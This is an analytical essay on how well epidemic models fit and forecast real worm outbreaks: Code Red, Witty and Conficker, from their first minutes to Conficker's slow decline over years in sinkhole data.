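When Rohloff and Başar simulated Code Red from a single host, they got nearly the same curve each time, shifted by up to several hours. Their scan rate gives a K of only 0.83 per hour, which makes the shifts more than twice as large as those in the table. When half the hosts were infected at the start, the runs were practically identical. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (2023) finds the same pattern in epidemics generally. Deterministic equations get the growth rate and the shape of the peak right, but early randomness leaves a lasting shift in the timing.

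Chance also delays a worm on average. A worm that starts from one host reaches the halfway point about 0.58/K later than the smooth curve does, which is 19 minutes for Code Red. *Epidemics with general generation interval distributions* (2009) found instead that an outbreak which takes off is likely to reach a given size sooner than the equations predict. But its example was a disease with a reproduction number of 1.5, where most introductions die out and the ones that survive tend to have spread quickly at first. A worm that infects dozens of machines before anyone cleans the first one rarely dies out, so the delay is the better prediction for worms.

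The 100 runs of the two-factor simulations differed by at most 0.227% of the population because the fixed intervals between attempts limited randomness at the start, so they are not a counterexample. Zou and colleagues attributed the agreement to the size of the population, saying that a huge number of random events average out. But the variance depends on the population only through K, and having a million hosts does not make the first ten infections less random.

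In the 2003 Code Red simulations, which also began with ten hosts but used random scanning, the slowest run reached the 2% mark 58 minutes after the fastest. The table's standard deviation of 11 minutes implies a similar gap of about 54 minutes across 100 runs. With a 58-minute gap, the fastest run would have infected 70% of the population by the time the slowest had infected 30%.

Forecasting is easier during an outbreak than before it, because most of the random variation has already happened. Once Code Red has infected 430 machines, chance can shift the timing of the rest of the outbreak by only a minute or two. Chance remains a serious problem for forecasts made before a worm's release and for judging defences that must act on the first few infections.

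### Witty's first ten seconds

Modellers could test their ideas on a new outbreak when the Witty worm began to spread at 04:45 UTC on March 20, 2004. It exploited a flaw in firewall and intrusion-detection products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), and the company had announced the flaw only a day or so earlier. Like Slammer, Witty fit in a single UDP packet and scanned as fast as its host's connection allowed. CAIDA estimated that about 12,000 hosts were vulnerable and found that the worm had infected most of them within 45 minutes.

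CAIDA's network telescope recorded 110 hosts infected with the Witty worm in the first ten seconds and 160 after thirty, followed by much slower growth. This start did not fit an SI curve. CAIDA calculated that the odds of one copy finding 110 victims that quickly by random scanning were worse than one in 10⁶⁰⁷, and concluded that the attacker had used either a list of targets or machines already under their control.

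Kumar and colleagues thought it more likely that the attacker had used a list of targets. Of 135 infected machines at a single US military site, 110 had appeared within ten seconds. They had all last booted 29 days earlier, perhaps after a site-wide upgrade, and they were running the ordinary worm, which made prior control by the attacker unlikely. The researchers also found one source whose packets did not match the worm's code, and identified it as the machine that had launched the outbreak. Its address belonged to a European Internet provider.

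Errata Security (2014) argued that the initial jump was a separate, very fast epidemic among sensors, not the result of a list. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspected all the traffic on a network, and a packet sent to any address they watched could infect them. A sensor watching a /16 was therefore 65,536 times as likely to be hit as an ordinary machine.

The SI formula makes this plausible. If 110 sensors each watched a different /16, and each infected machine sent CAIDA's reported average of 357 scans a second, K would be 0.6 per second. Half the sensors would be infected within about eight seconds of the first. CAIDA's tiny probability applies only if each machine could be infected through only one address.

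Errata Security's main evidence is leftover data in the packets. The launch program sent 647-byte packets, but the worm padded its own to at least 768 bytes with whatever was in the host's memory, and later copies passed that padding on. A list of a hundred targets should have left about a hundred versions of the 121 bytes of padding, but Errata Security found two.

Kumar and colleagues had rejected the sensor explanation because many machines began scanning before any worm packet had reached their own /16. But according to Errata Security, the Army's sensors had addresses from one central range but monitored networks elsewhere, so Kumar and colleagues may have checked the wrong addresses. The padding seems the stronger evidence, although an attacker could in principle have forged it. Either way, an SI model with identical hosts and one starting point would have failed to predict the first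 minute of the spread.

The jump also makes the share of infected hosts a less reliable guide to when an estimate will settle. Witty had infected more than 1% of its population within thirty seconds, before a system that counted scans by the minute could have measured any trend. Zou and colleagues had simulated a version of Code Red that started with a list of 1,000 targets, and their filter worked well, but those targets were only 0.3% of the population and the worm then took 69 minutes to reach 2%.

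### What the packets revealed

Kumar and colleagues reconstructed much of the outbreak from the worm's random number generator. Each packet's destination and size contained parts of four consecutive outputs, enough to work out the generator's full state. From any two packets that reached the telescope from the same infected machine, they could calculate how many packets it had sent in between, and therefore its actual sending rate.

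About half the infected machines had a 100-megabit connection to their local network and a quarter had a 10-megabit one, but CAIDA found that 61% got only 11 to 60 packets a second through to the wider Internet. Machines with heavy losses were also more likely to have infected neighbours. Only 20% of them were the only infected machine in their /16, compared with 50% of those with lighter losses. These findings contradict the SI model's assumption of equal, constant scan rates, and support the idea from the Slammer models that infected machines compete for a shared link.

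As a result, average scan rates were a poor guide to Witty's speed. Kumar and colleagues' curves imply that the worm had infected about 37% of its eventual victims after 1,000 seconds. Starting the SI model from the 160 hosts infected at thirty seconds gives:

| Scans per second per host | K per hour | Share infected after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 357 (CAIDA's average) | 3.6 | 3% |
| 970 (CAIDA's average at the peak) | 9.8 | 16% |
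| 1,400 (needed to match the data) | 14 | 37% |

The early hosts probably scanned faster than either average because their links were not yet congested. Kumar and colleagues found that, in the first ten minutes, the best-connected machines could send packets across the Internet as fast as they generated them.

The model's central assumption, that infection depends on random hits, held up well. Witty's generator never produced 10% of addresses and produced another 10% twice in every cycle, so machines at the repeated addresses should have faced double the risk. After 1,000 seconds, the worm had infected about a third of its eventual victims at ordinary addresses. Double the risk should raise that share to 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. The observed share at the repeated addresses was about half.

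The reconstruction also revealed flaws in the telescope data. CAIDA's telescope lost about 30% of the packets once its link had filled. A second telescope, at the University of Wisconsin, gave different speeds for many of the same machines. Even after correction for losses at the telescopes, the two sets of estimates agreed within 5% for only 29 of about 900 domains. CAIDA received traffic from American universities more reliably, while Wisconsin had better connections to commercial networks. These errors affect early warning less than later analysis, because the CAIDA telescope seems to have lost few packets in the first 800 seconds.

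### A worm that destroyed its hosts

After every 20,000 packets, Witty picked one of eight disk numbers at random and, if that disk existed, overwrote about 65 kilobytes of it, which eventually crashed the machine. The SI model omits this damage, and a fixed removal rate describes it badly because machines that send packets faster also damage their disks faster.

Counting packets makes more sense than counting hours. With 12,000 vulnerable hosts, a worm has to send about 358,000 random packets to hit one of them. On a machine with a single disk, Witty overwrote a block once per 160,000 packets on average. If two overwrites had usually been enough to stop a machine, each host would have infected fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic would have failed.

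Most machines lasted much longer. Half were inactive after 12 hours, some because of patching, traffic filters or changes of address. A machine sending at the average speed for 12 hours would have hit about 43 vulnerable hosts. If hosts dropped out at a steady rate, only about 4% would have done so in the first 45 minutes, so leaving out the damage had little effect on a forecast of the rise in infections, but it would have made any forecast for the next day badly wrong.

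### How much notice a forecast could give

A worm's growth rate was the easiest quantity to estimate early, but the time left to respond varied widely. In the Code Red simulation, the worm had infected 2% of its population about 130 minutes before it would have infected half. In the Slammer simulation, about 50 seconds remained once the worm had infected 1%, so Zou and colleagues considered automatic defences the only option against such a worm. For Witty, five minutes of data would have covered less than two doublings after the initial jump and left about 14 minutes to respond.

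The halfway point was also predictable for a worm as slow as Code Red. When 2% of vulnerable machines are infected, a 10% error in K shifts the forecast by about 13 minutes. If K is right but N is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast is off by about 23 minutes. Staniford's forecast on August 1, 2001 shows that this method could work on real data, although the outbreak was well advanced by then.

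The final size was much harder to predict than the growth rate. With the fitted K of 1.8 per hour, the formula for N gives 195,000 vulnerable machines if each sent the 11 probes a second that CAIDA recorded. If those probes included two repeats of each attempt, it gives about 585,000, while the telescope counted 359,000. An early forecast of Code Red's size could therefore have been wrong by more than half, even with a perfect estimate of its growth rate.

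Early counts contained almost no information about how long an outbreak would last. Reading a worm's code could help, since the code revealed Code Red's stopping date and Witty's attacks on the disk, but it could not show how quickly owners would clean their machines.

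## Conficker's first day in 2008 and the three-route model

Code Red and Slammer picked addresses at random, so a single growth rate K could describe how fast an infected host found new victims. Conficker, which some antivirus companies called Downadup, also searched nearby networks. A 2015 model of its first day divides the spread into three routes.

Conficker exploited a flaw in the Windows Server service, which handles file and printer sharing. Microsoft released a patch on October 23, 2008, four weeks before the outbreak. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) dates what was probably the first scan from an infected host to 01:44 UTC on November 21. Until then, the CAIDA telescope had recorded at most 3,222 addresses an hour probing port 445, the port the worm used to reach the flaw. Between 17:00 and 18:00 that day, it recorded 114,911.

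### How Conficker chose its targets

Symantec's *The Downadup Codex*, a collection of the company's analyses from 2008 and 2009, describes four kinds of scan. The worm tried every address in its local network, retried the last 100 machines it had infected, and tried random addresses. In parallel, it scanned each new victim's own /24 (a block of 256 addresses) and the ten /24 blocks just below it. To make the owner less likely to notice, it paused for 0.1 to 2 seconds after each scan and adjusted the number of simultaneous attacks to the machine's bandwidth.

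A bug limited the random scans to a quarter of the address space. Irwin, in *A Network Telescope perspective of the Conficker outbreak*, explains that the worm put a 15-bit random number into a 16-bit field, so the second and fourth numbers of every address it generated were below 128. A machine at an address ending in .200 could therefore catch the worm from a neighbour but not from a random scan.

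A second variant, Conficker B, appeared at the end of December 2008. It could also copy itself to USB sticks, where it posed as the option to open the folder, and to shared folders on other machines, trying more than 240 common passwords. The first variant, Conficker A, had relied on downloading a public file that matched addresses to countries, and its attacks were hampered after the file's owner removed it from the web. Conficker B fixed this weakness. Both variants generated a list of 250 domain names a day and checked them for instructions, which later allowed researchers to set up sinkholes. An update in March 2009 had no means of spreading.

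Only variant A existed on November 21, and the evidence on how it chose targets is mixed. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran analysed both variants and found that A spread only through the Windows flaw. They describe only random scanning. Aben also lists local and neighbourhood scanning, but was writing in February 2009 and does not separate the variants. Symantec's description of the four scans also dates from after B's release. However, Symantec says elsewhere that losing the country file reduced A to spreading within networks it had already infected, so A probably did scan locally, though the evidence for neighbourhood scanning on the first day is weaker.

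### Three ways to catch the worm

As with Code Red II, the SI model does not fit local scanning, because local scans succeed often at first but soon run out of vulnerable machines. If the roughly 430,000 machines infected on the first day had been spread evenly over the Internet, a random scan would have hit one about once in 10,000 attempts. Inside a /24 that already had an infected host, an average of 3.7 other machines were vulnerable, so a local scan would have succeeded about once in 70 attempts.

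Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2015), in *Hybrid Epidemics*, built their model around the chance that a susceptible host escapes infection. Time advances in ten-minute steps. An infected host divides its effort among global (random), local and neighbourhood scanning, marked by the subscripts g, l and n. For each route, α is the share of effort the host puts into it, and β is the chance per step that the host would infect a given host within range if it used only that route.

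Suppose there are I infected hosts and M networks with vulnerable machines, where a network is a /24. An average network then contains I/M infected hosts. If *m* of its ten neighbours also have vulnerable machines, those neighbours contain mI/M infected hosts between them. The chances of escaping each route for one step are:

P_g = (1 − α_g β_g)^I

P_l = (1 − α_l β_l)^(I/M)

P_n = (1 − α_n β_n)^(mI/M)

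A host stays susceptible only if it escapes all three, so P = P_g P_l P_n. With a removal rate of γ per step, the update equations are:

S(t+1) = S(t) P(t)

I(t+1) = I(t) + S(t) [1 − P(t)] − γ I(t)

R(t+1) = R(t) + γ I(t)

Zhang and colleagues counted 3,945 infected hosts at 04:00 and 423,899 that the worm had yet to infect. With their parameters, the equations give about 570 new infections in the next ten minutes: 115 by global scanning, 310 by local scanning and 140 through the neighbourhood. They also give about 250 recoveries in that time.

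The equations do not track which networks are infected. They spread infected hosts evenly, at 0.04 per network, although local scanning makes infections cluster. All three exponents are proportional to I, so P is a constant raised to the power I, as in a model with one route. The parameters give a reproduction number of 2.3 and an initial doubling time of about an hour and a half. Any other split among the routes with the same total would produce almost the same curve, so a good match to the curve cannot show that the split is right.

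### Assigning infections to routes

The split comes from a separate analysis of the CAIDA telescope data. Zhang and colleagues discarded addresses that had also appeared in the data for November 12 or 19, to remove unrelated scanners. They counted each remaining address that probed port 445 as infected from its first probe, and found 430,135 infected addresses in 92,267 networks. They then assigned each new infection to one of three routes. An infection was local if another host in the same /24 was already infected. If not, it came through the neighbourhood if one of the ten neighbouring blocks had an infected host, and was global otherwise.

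| Route | Addresses searched | Infections assigned | Share of effort (α) | Infection rate per step (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 2³⁰ | 16% | 89.1% | 0.000000077 |
| Local | 256 | 61% | 5.3% | 0.32 |
| Neighbourhood | 2,560 | 23% | 5.6% | 0.032 |

The rule is biased towards the local route because it counts a random hit as local whenever another machine in the block is already infected. If a worm that scanned only at random had infected the same 430,135 hosts and none had recovered, the rule would count every infection after the first in each network as local, or 79% of the total. Recovery lowers that figure, but not necessarily below the 61% that Zhang and colleagues found. At the model's peak, a fifth of all hosts are infected at once, so a new victim in an average network would already have an infected neighbour 56% of the time by chance.

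The bug in the random number generator offers a better test, which the rule does not use. About half of local and neighbourhood victims should have addresses that random scanning cannot reach, because their last number is above 127. If 84% of infections came by those two routes, random scanning should be able to reach roughly 58% of all victims. Aben found that the reachable share of new scanning addresses was about 25% before the outbreak, as expected by chance, and rose above 70% between 01:30 and 05:00. Aben concluded that random scanning was probably the main route in those hours. The share then declined slowly, which could reflect other routes or machines changing addresses. Local scanning may have become more important later in the day, but the rule probably exaggerates its role.

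### Eight probes a minute

The three infection rates in the table are all calculated from one number, λ, the number of probes a host makes per step. Zhang and colleagues assume that any probe reaching a vulnerable machine infects it, so each β is λ divided by the number of addresses searched. With λ at 82.5, the local rate is 82.5/256, or 0.32. This rate is high only because a local scan has few addresses to choose from. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to computers in the same network tending to share vulnerabilities, which is plausible for real networks but plays no part in the calculation.

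A λ of 82.5 means about eight probes a minute, a rate Zhang and colleagues describe as deliberately slow to avoid detection. The real worm scanned much faster. In a trace published by Aben, starting at 01:48 UTC on the first day, an infected host tried 12 different telescope addresses in 67 seconds. The telescope receives one random scan in 256, so the host was making more than 2,000 attempts a minute. Windows assigns connection numbers in order, and calculating the rate from the host's numbers gives about the same result.

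That host may have been unusually fast, but Irwin's data suggest that the average was high too. Irwin's telescope in South Africa had only 256 addresses, and the worm could not reach half of them, yet by the end of November 21 more than 250 different sources were probing it each hour. To produce that many hits, the roughly 115,000 active hosts would have needed to average about 300 random scans a minute, about forty times the rate in the model.

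The most likely explanation is that most attacks on vulnerable machines failed. Firewalls blocked some, and a victim also had to connect back to its attacker to download the worm, which home routers often prevented. The model's eight probes a minute is better read as the rate that would have been enough if every attack had worked. Firewalls usually stand between networks, so random scans probably failed more often than local ones. If so, even more than 89% of the worm's scanning was global.

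### Could one route have been enough?

Zhang and colleagues call Conficker a "critically hybrid" epidemic, one that needs a mixture of routes because none would cause a significant outbreak alone. A companion paper, *Optimizing Hybrid Spreading in Metapopulations*, shows that such epidemics are possible in theory. Whether Conficker meets this definition depends on which route is considered.

Local scanning alone would have failed because the worm would never have left the networks where it started. Neighbourhood scanning alone produced a large but very slow outbreak in the paper's simulations, which used 100,000 networks of five vulnerable hosts each. This result contradicts the paper's summary that the worm would have vanished with any single route.

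Zhang and colleagues argue that the infection rate for global scanning, β_g, is many orders of magnitude below the recovery rate. But β_g is the chance of infecting one particular host, and there were 430,135 hosts to infect. Multiplying the two gives 0.033 new infections per step, and the recovery rate is 0.064, so the reproduction number is about 0.5. Their conclusion still follows from their parameters, but the rates differ by a factor of two instead of several orders of magnitude.

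Given the doubts about the data, that margin is too small to show that global scanning could not have sustained the outbreak by itself. In the model, each infected host infects 2.3 others, about 0.5 of them by global scanning. If around 30% of the other infections were really random hits that the rule mislabelled, global scanning would have been enough. The conclusion also depends on how quickly hosts recovered.

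### What "recovered" means

Zhang and colleagues report a mean recovery time of 156 minutes, and suggest that hosts recovered because people switched them off or updated their antivirus software. They counted a host as recovered from its last probe that day, although a host can stop probing for other reasons.

Slow scanning is one reason an infection could look shorter than it was. At the model's rate, an infected host would make about seven global probes a minute and hit the telescope only once every 35 minutes on average. Its first hit would typically come 35 minutes after the infection began and its last 35 minutes before it ended, cutting more than an hour from the apparent infection. A host that hit the telescope only once would seem to recover as soon as it caught the worm. Most hosts scanned faster than the model's rate, but some hardly scanned at all. In their longer report, *An Analysis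 of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009), Porras and colleagues describe an infected test machine that sent very few scans in eight hours from behind a home-style router.

For a fast scanner, the time of the last probe is a good estimate of when the machine went offline or changed its address. Neither event removed Conficker, which, unlike Code Red, installed itself to run every time Windows started. A computer switched off at 15:00 and turned on again the next morning was still infected, but the model counts it as permanently immune. Some of the early "recoveries" may have been unrelated scanners, since comparing the data with two earlier days would not have removed those that had not appeared before.

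If machines stayed infectious for about seven hours on average, with the same early growth and the same division of infections among routes, global scanning alone would have exceeded the epidemic threshold. Seven hours is not long for a worm that survives a reboot, so the claim that Conficker needed several routes to spread at all is unproven, though local scanning may well have made it spread faster.

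### A prediction made afterwards

Zhang and colleagues write that their predictions "closely match the measurement data". The predicted curve starts at 04:00 on November 21, but its parameters are averages from 04:00 to 16:00 that day. It also depends on the number of susceptible hosts at 04:00, which they obtained by counting every host that became infected before midnight. Nobody could have drawn the curve at 04:00, so it is a fit to the day's data rather than a prediction. Estimating the parameters from the data up to 08:00 and forecasting the rest of the day would have been a fairer test.

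Running the equations beyond 16:00 gives a rough idea of how a forecast would have done. At midnight, about 16% of the 430,135 hosts in the model are still uninfected, although the telescope had seen all of them infected by then. About 16,000 hosts in the model are still spreading the worm at midnight, and fewer than 1,000 are by noon the next day. But Aben found that scanning settled into a stable daily cycle that lasted into December, and on December 1 the telescope counted 145,586 addresses in an hour. The model describes a one-day outbreak because it treats every machine that went quiet as cured.

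### Where the victims were

A much larger count, made a year later, shows how unevenly Conficker's victims were distributed. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) analysed 24.9 million addresses that contacted sinkholes in the first eight days of January 2010. Three ranges of addresses contained 87% of them. Two Chinese network operators accounted for 28%, China as a whole for 34%, and North America for 1.1%. In one Vietnamese /16, more than 60% of all possible addresses appeared in the data.

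This clustering supports treating networks separately in a model of Conficker. Local scanning is far more productive in blocks where most addresses were infected than in blocks with one victim, and that difference is lost in an average of 4.7 vulnerable hosts per network.

The data are weaker evidence that local scanning caused the clusters, because vulnerable machines were already concentrated. Porras and colleagues noted that infections were dense where unlicensed copies of Windows were common and patching was rare. A worm that scanned only at random would have infected machines in the same places. Changing addresses also make clusters look denser. In the largest single domain in the data, with 1.7 million addresses, more than 99% of the host names included the word "dynamic".

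However, random scanning cannot explain all of the infected addresses, because it can reach at most half of any /16. In the Vietnamese block, at least 7,500 infected addresses were out of its range. Irwin's figures to September 2009 imply that about 59% of some four million addresses were also out of range. Those machines either caught the worm by another route or moved to a new address after a random scan had infected them. By then variant B could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders, so even the infections that did not come from random scanning are little evidence of how the worm spread on its first day.

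## Conficker's persistence after 2009 and what the models missed

The three-route model predicted that Conficker would be almost gone by noon on its second day. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected, even though Microsoft had patched the flaw before the first infection, the worm's creators had abandoned it, and defenders controlled the domain names it checked for instructions.

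The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics, formed in early 2009 to defend against the worm. Every day it registered or blocked the 250 domain names that infected machines would try. Two slips in March let the worm's creators update part of their network, which they used in April to sell fake antivirus software, but they never regained control of the rest. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) relays the journalist Mark Bowden's explanation that the creators were probably Ukrainian criminals whose worm had become too conspicuous to use.

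*Conficker Working Group* (2011), The Rendon Group's review for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the group's members considered shutting out the worm's authors their biggest success and failing to clean the infected machines their biggest failure. The remaining infections provided an unusually clean test of how long a worm lasts. From mid-2009 nobody was controlling the worm and its code no longer changed, so the size of the infected population depended on what owners did to their machines.

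### The sinkhole record

Asghari and colleagues obtained the defenders' sinkhole logs for February 2009 to September 2014. Most infected machines contacted the sinkholes about once a day, so the logs covered nearly the whole infected population.

The logs contain an average of 178 million addresses a year, far more than the number of infected machines. SRI International, the research institute where Porras and colleagues worked, had found the same discrepancy in early 2009. It had recorded 4.7 million addresses for Conficker A and 6.7 million for Conficker B, but estimated that fewer than one million machines with A and fewer than three million with B were active.

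In the sinkhole logs for February 2011, Asghari and colleagues saw the total number of distinct addresses keep rising in a straight line through the end of the week, while the daily count stayed level. The late additions were mostly old infections under new addresses. The line was much steeper for Germany, where providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, than for the Netherlands, where a customer could keep one for months. A weekly count would therefore have made Germany look much more infected than it was. They instead used the average number of distinct addresses per hour. This misses machines that did not contact the sinkhole in a given hour, but if the missing share is roughly constant, it does not affect the measured rate of decline. They fault the sinkhole study by Shin and colleagues for not correcting for address changes.

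The researchers also had to deal with gaps in the data, because the sinkholes were sometimes offline for hours and once for several weeks. They discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months. They dropped India, where providers commonly put many customers behind one IP address, and Malaysia, where long irregular gaps suggested filtering at the national level. They then divided the count for each of the remaining 62 countries by its number of broadband subscribers.

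Infection curves look much alike across countries. Infections grew, levelled off, and then slowly declined, and in most countries they peaked around the end of 2010. At the peak, the median country had one infected address per thousand subscribers, but countries ranged from one in ten thousand to more than one in a hundred. No outside event explains why infections began to fall. The patches were all available by early 2009, and the Conficker arrests came in mid-2011, after the decline had started. The researchers think that Conficker had run out of vulnerable machines.

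### Growth and decay in two pieces

An SIR model produces this rise, plateau and decline, and Asghari and colleagues tried several epidemic models before abandoning them. SIR fitted the data reasonably well, but it assumes that a cleaned machine is never reinfected, and reinfection was a serious problem for some companies. It also assumes constant infection and recovery rates, which is hard to believe over six years. For some countries, different combinations of parameters fitted equally well, so the models could not be used to compare how quickly countries cleaned their machines, which was the purpose of the study.

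They replaced the epidemic model with two curves joined at the peak. If t_p is the time of the peak, the number of infected machines is

L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) before t_p

H e^(−g(t − t_p)) after t_p

The first curve is logistic, with growth rate r, midpoint t₀ and upper limit L. The second starts at the peak height H and falls by a constant percentage per unit of time, set by the decay rate g. The second curve has no terms for susceptible machines or contact between hosts, so it describes the decline without giving a mechanism for it.

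The fits were good, with R² (the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1 in every country. SIR did worse almost everywhere, mainly because it rounds off the sharp peaks. On a logarithmic scale, the declines are nearly straight, which suggests that machines dropped out one by one at a steady rate rather than in large clean-ups.

The median decay rate of Conficker infections across countries was 0.009 per week, which corresponds to a decline of 37% a year, or a halving every 77 weeks. The paper describes a constant daily percentage, but it multiplies the rate by 52 to convert it to years, so the rate is weekly. Infections fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest.

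### Clean-up programmes and broadband speed

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres that collected data on infected machines, passed it to Internet providers and helped customers remove infections. Asghari and colleagues compared decay rates in countries with and without these centres and found no significant difference (p = 0.54). The centres had no visible effect on growth or peak height either.

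The test did not show that the programmes helped, but with only six or seven countries in the group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Staff at the German centre said that much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place before the centre opened in 2010. The Dutch figures suggest that determined providers could speed up removal, though one country is not enough to be sure. Consumer Internet providers' networks held 72% of the infected machines in the Netherlands in 2010 and 37% in 2013, so infections on those networks must have shrunk by more than three-quarters relative to infections elsewhere in the country. The two largest Dutch providers were running their own clean-up schemes.

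In the SI model, K is proportional to the scan rate, so a worm should spread faster where connections are faster, other things being equal. But during Conficker's growth phase, its growth rate tended to be lower in countries with faster average broadband (rank correlation −0.30).

The paper acknowledges that countries differed in more than connection speed. Countries with fast connections are mostly rich, and rich countries had fewer unlicensed and unpatched copies of Windows for the worm to find. The measured growth rate is also net of removal, so quicker cleaning in richer countries would lower it further. By the time the sinkhole data begin, Conficker had also been spreading for weeks through USB sticks and shared folders, which don't depend on Internet connection speed. The formula for K may still have been correct for each random scan. But scan speed evidently had little influence on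 growth over a year or more, whereas it had almost entirely determined Slammer's pace.

### Letting the removal rate change

Two of the three Delft authors returned to epidemic models with the same data. Märtens, Asghari and colleagues, in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution*, kept the infection rate constant, since the worm's code had stopped changing, and let the removal rate vary. If y is the infected share of the population, b the infection rate and δ(t) the removal rate at time t, then

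dy/dt = b y (1 − y) − δ(t) y

Cleaned machines become susceptible again, as in any SIS model, but a high enough removal rate δ has nearly the same effect as immunity because reinfected machines are quickly cleaned. The team modeled the accumulated removal (the integral of δ) as a polynomial and fitted its coefficients to the data. They did not know how many machines were vulnerable, so they scaled each series to peak at 0.9.

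The model reached an R² of 0.99 for the worldwide count with a polynomial of degree 3 or higher, but plain SIR did too, with one parameter fewer than the degree-3 version. The polynomial model did better than SIR in most of the 40 countries, especially late in the decline, when infections in some of them had almost stopped falling. SIR's infection curve cannot level off above zero. Results varied much more across the 30 individual networks with the most infected addresses. No model fitted four of them, partly because some records had gaps of months or years, and in at least one network infections seem to have risen again after the peak.

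Märtens and colleagues read the fitted δ(t) as a history of the removal effort, which started very low, rose steeply and then levelled off. But their published coefficients make δ negative for roughly the first nine months, which would mean that removal was adding infected machines. The negative values probably reflect growth that was faster than a constant infection rate allows, perhaps because the number of reachable machines was still increasing. They warn that many combinations of parameters give similar curves, which "makes it nearly impossible to draw security insights with confidence".

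The same ambiguity ruins the model as a forecast. Continuing the degree-3 and degree-4 versions past September 2014, where the data end, gives these infected populations as a share of the worldwide peak:

| Date | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2010 | 97% | 98% |
| Late 2011 | 47% | 46% |
| Early 2014 | 18% | 18% |
| September 2014 | 17% | 14% |
| Autumn 2015 | 24% | 7% |
| Spring 2016 | 38% | 3% |

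The curves are practically identical for most of the five and a half years, but twenty months later one shows the worm making a strong comeback and the other shows it nearly extinct. Polynomials are well known to extrapolate badly, and the authors did not propose using theirs this way. Still, the divergence is a good reason to doubt the remark by Asghari and colleagues that unstable parameter estimates are no problem when the aim is to predict an outbreak. The instability matters a great deal when forecasting the next few years, though it may do little harm over the next few hours.

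### Two and a half hours and two years

Zhang and colleagues measured an average recovery time of 156 minutes on Conficker's first day. The median decay rate of 0.009 a week corresponds to a time of 1/0.009, or about 111 weeks, roughly 7,000 times as long. A million infected machines would fall to one in a day and a half at the first rate, but in almost 30 years at the second.

Both numbers could be correct, because they measure different things. In the first-day figure, a computer switched off for the night counts as recovered. The 111 weeks come from hourly averages over years, in which the same computer still counts as infected as long as it keeps reappearing.

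The first-day record ended at midnight, some 22 hours after the first scan, so an infection that would last two years looked no longer than one that lasted until the evening. Better statistics would not have helped, because forecasting duration would have required following a sample of infected machines for weeks, as Moore and colleagues did after Code Red when they checked daily whether owners had patched.

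The 156 minutes were meant to measure removal alone, while the 111 weeks measure removal minus reinfection, which is another difference that matters even with perfect data. A decline of 0.9% a week could mean that owners cleaned 0.9% of infected machines and the worm infected no new ones, or that they cleaned 5% and the worm added new infections equal to 4.1%. So 111 weeks is not how long a typical machine stayed infected. For late 2011, the degree-3 version of the model by Märtens and colleagues implies an average infection of about 28 weeks, and the degree-4 version about 39 weeks. SIR, which has no reinfection, needs longer infections to produce the same decline.

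Conficker B also appeared after the first day, with new ways of spreading and avoiding removal, which no analysis of the November data could have anticipated.

### The decline after 2014

Asghari and colleagues used their exponential to describe the past, but it is easy to extend. If the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year from a million in September 2014, about 96,000 would remain five years later.

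The 37% is a median over countries, but the world total seems to have fallen at a similar rate up to 2014, which suggests that the countries with the most infections were not unusual. The worldwide curve that Märtens and colleagues fitted falls by about 36% a year between spring 2010 and early 2014. Microsoft estimated that roughly 3.2 million computers were infected around when Bowden's book on the worm came out in 2011. If that estimate dates from late in the year, the decline to a million was about 33% a year.

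Later worldwide figures are scarcer and less well documented. Lemos (2016), in *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*, reports Working Group data showing Conficker traffic from some 600,000 addresses in June 2016, compared with the group's July 2009 count of more than 5.5 million active addresses (Internet News, *Researchers*, 2009). In July 2019, Bekker gave an estimate of "as many as 500,000" Windows systems without saying how it was calculated.

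| Date | Reported figure | Basis | Curve at 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | 3.2 million | computers, estimated | 3.9 million |
| September 2014 | nearly 1 million | machines, from sinkhole data | 1 million (starting point) |
| June 2016 | 600,000 | addresses | 440,000 |
| July 2019 | up to 500,000 | systems, method unknown | 105,000 |

The 2016 figure is compatible with the curve, since the number of addresses can be higher or lower than the number of machines. The 2019 figure is nearly five times the curve's value. If accurate, it implies an average decline of only 13% a year since 2014, slower than in the slowest countries in the Delft study. But "as many as" indicates an upper limit, and people tend to repeat round numbers about old worms for years after they were first measured.

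Antivirus detections also suggest that the decline slowed. Trend Micro recorded 2.56 million Conficker detections in 2012. Dark Reading's *Conficker* gives the company's later totals as about 290,000 in 2015, 300,000 in 2016 and 330,000 in 2017, with a few weeks of 2017 left to count. A decline of 37% a year from 2015 would have left about 115,000 in 2017. But these totals count attacks blocked on Trend Micro customers' machines, so they depend on how many customers the company had, and one infected computer can produce many detections. For the same reason, the 150,000 detections a month that Smarter MSP relays for September 2020 are a poor guide to how many machines were infected. F-Secure's *What we’ve learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery* also counts attempts, of which there were still millions a year a decade after the outbreak.

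The latest count of addresses covers only Hong Kong. The *Hong Kong Security Watch Report*, from the city's computer emergency team, HKCERT, put the daily maximum at 179 in late 2023, up 1.7% on the previous quarter. A decline of 37% a year would have meant an 11% drop, though with so few machines one quarter's change could easily be chance. Hong Kong has about a thousandth of the world's population, so if it were typical, there would be about 190,000 addresses worldwide, compared with the 13,000 the curve predicts. This estimate is very crude, and a daily maximum is higher than an hourly average, but the estimate is about fifteen times the curve's figure, so it could be far too high and still exceed it.

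So the decline probably slowed after 2014, although nobody can say by how much. When populations shrink at different rates, the decline in their total slows because the fast-shrinking ones disappear and the slow ones come to dominate. If half of the million machines were in countries with a weekly decay rate of 0.005 and the other half in countries with a rate of 0.013, about 160,000 would be left by July 2019, compared with 105,000 at a uniform rate of 0.009. Differences between countries alone therefore cannot explain a figure of 500,000. Differences between owners could, if a large minority of the machines belonged to people who were never going to do anything about them.

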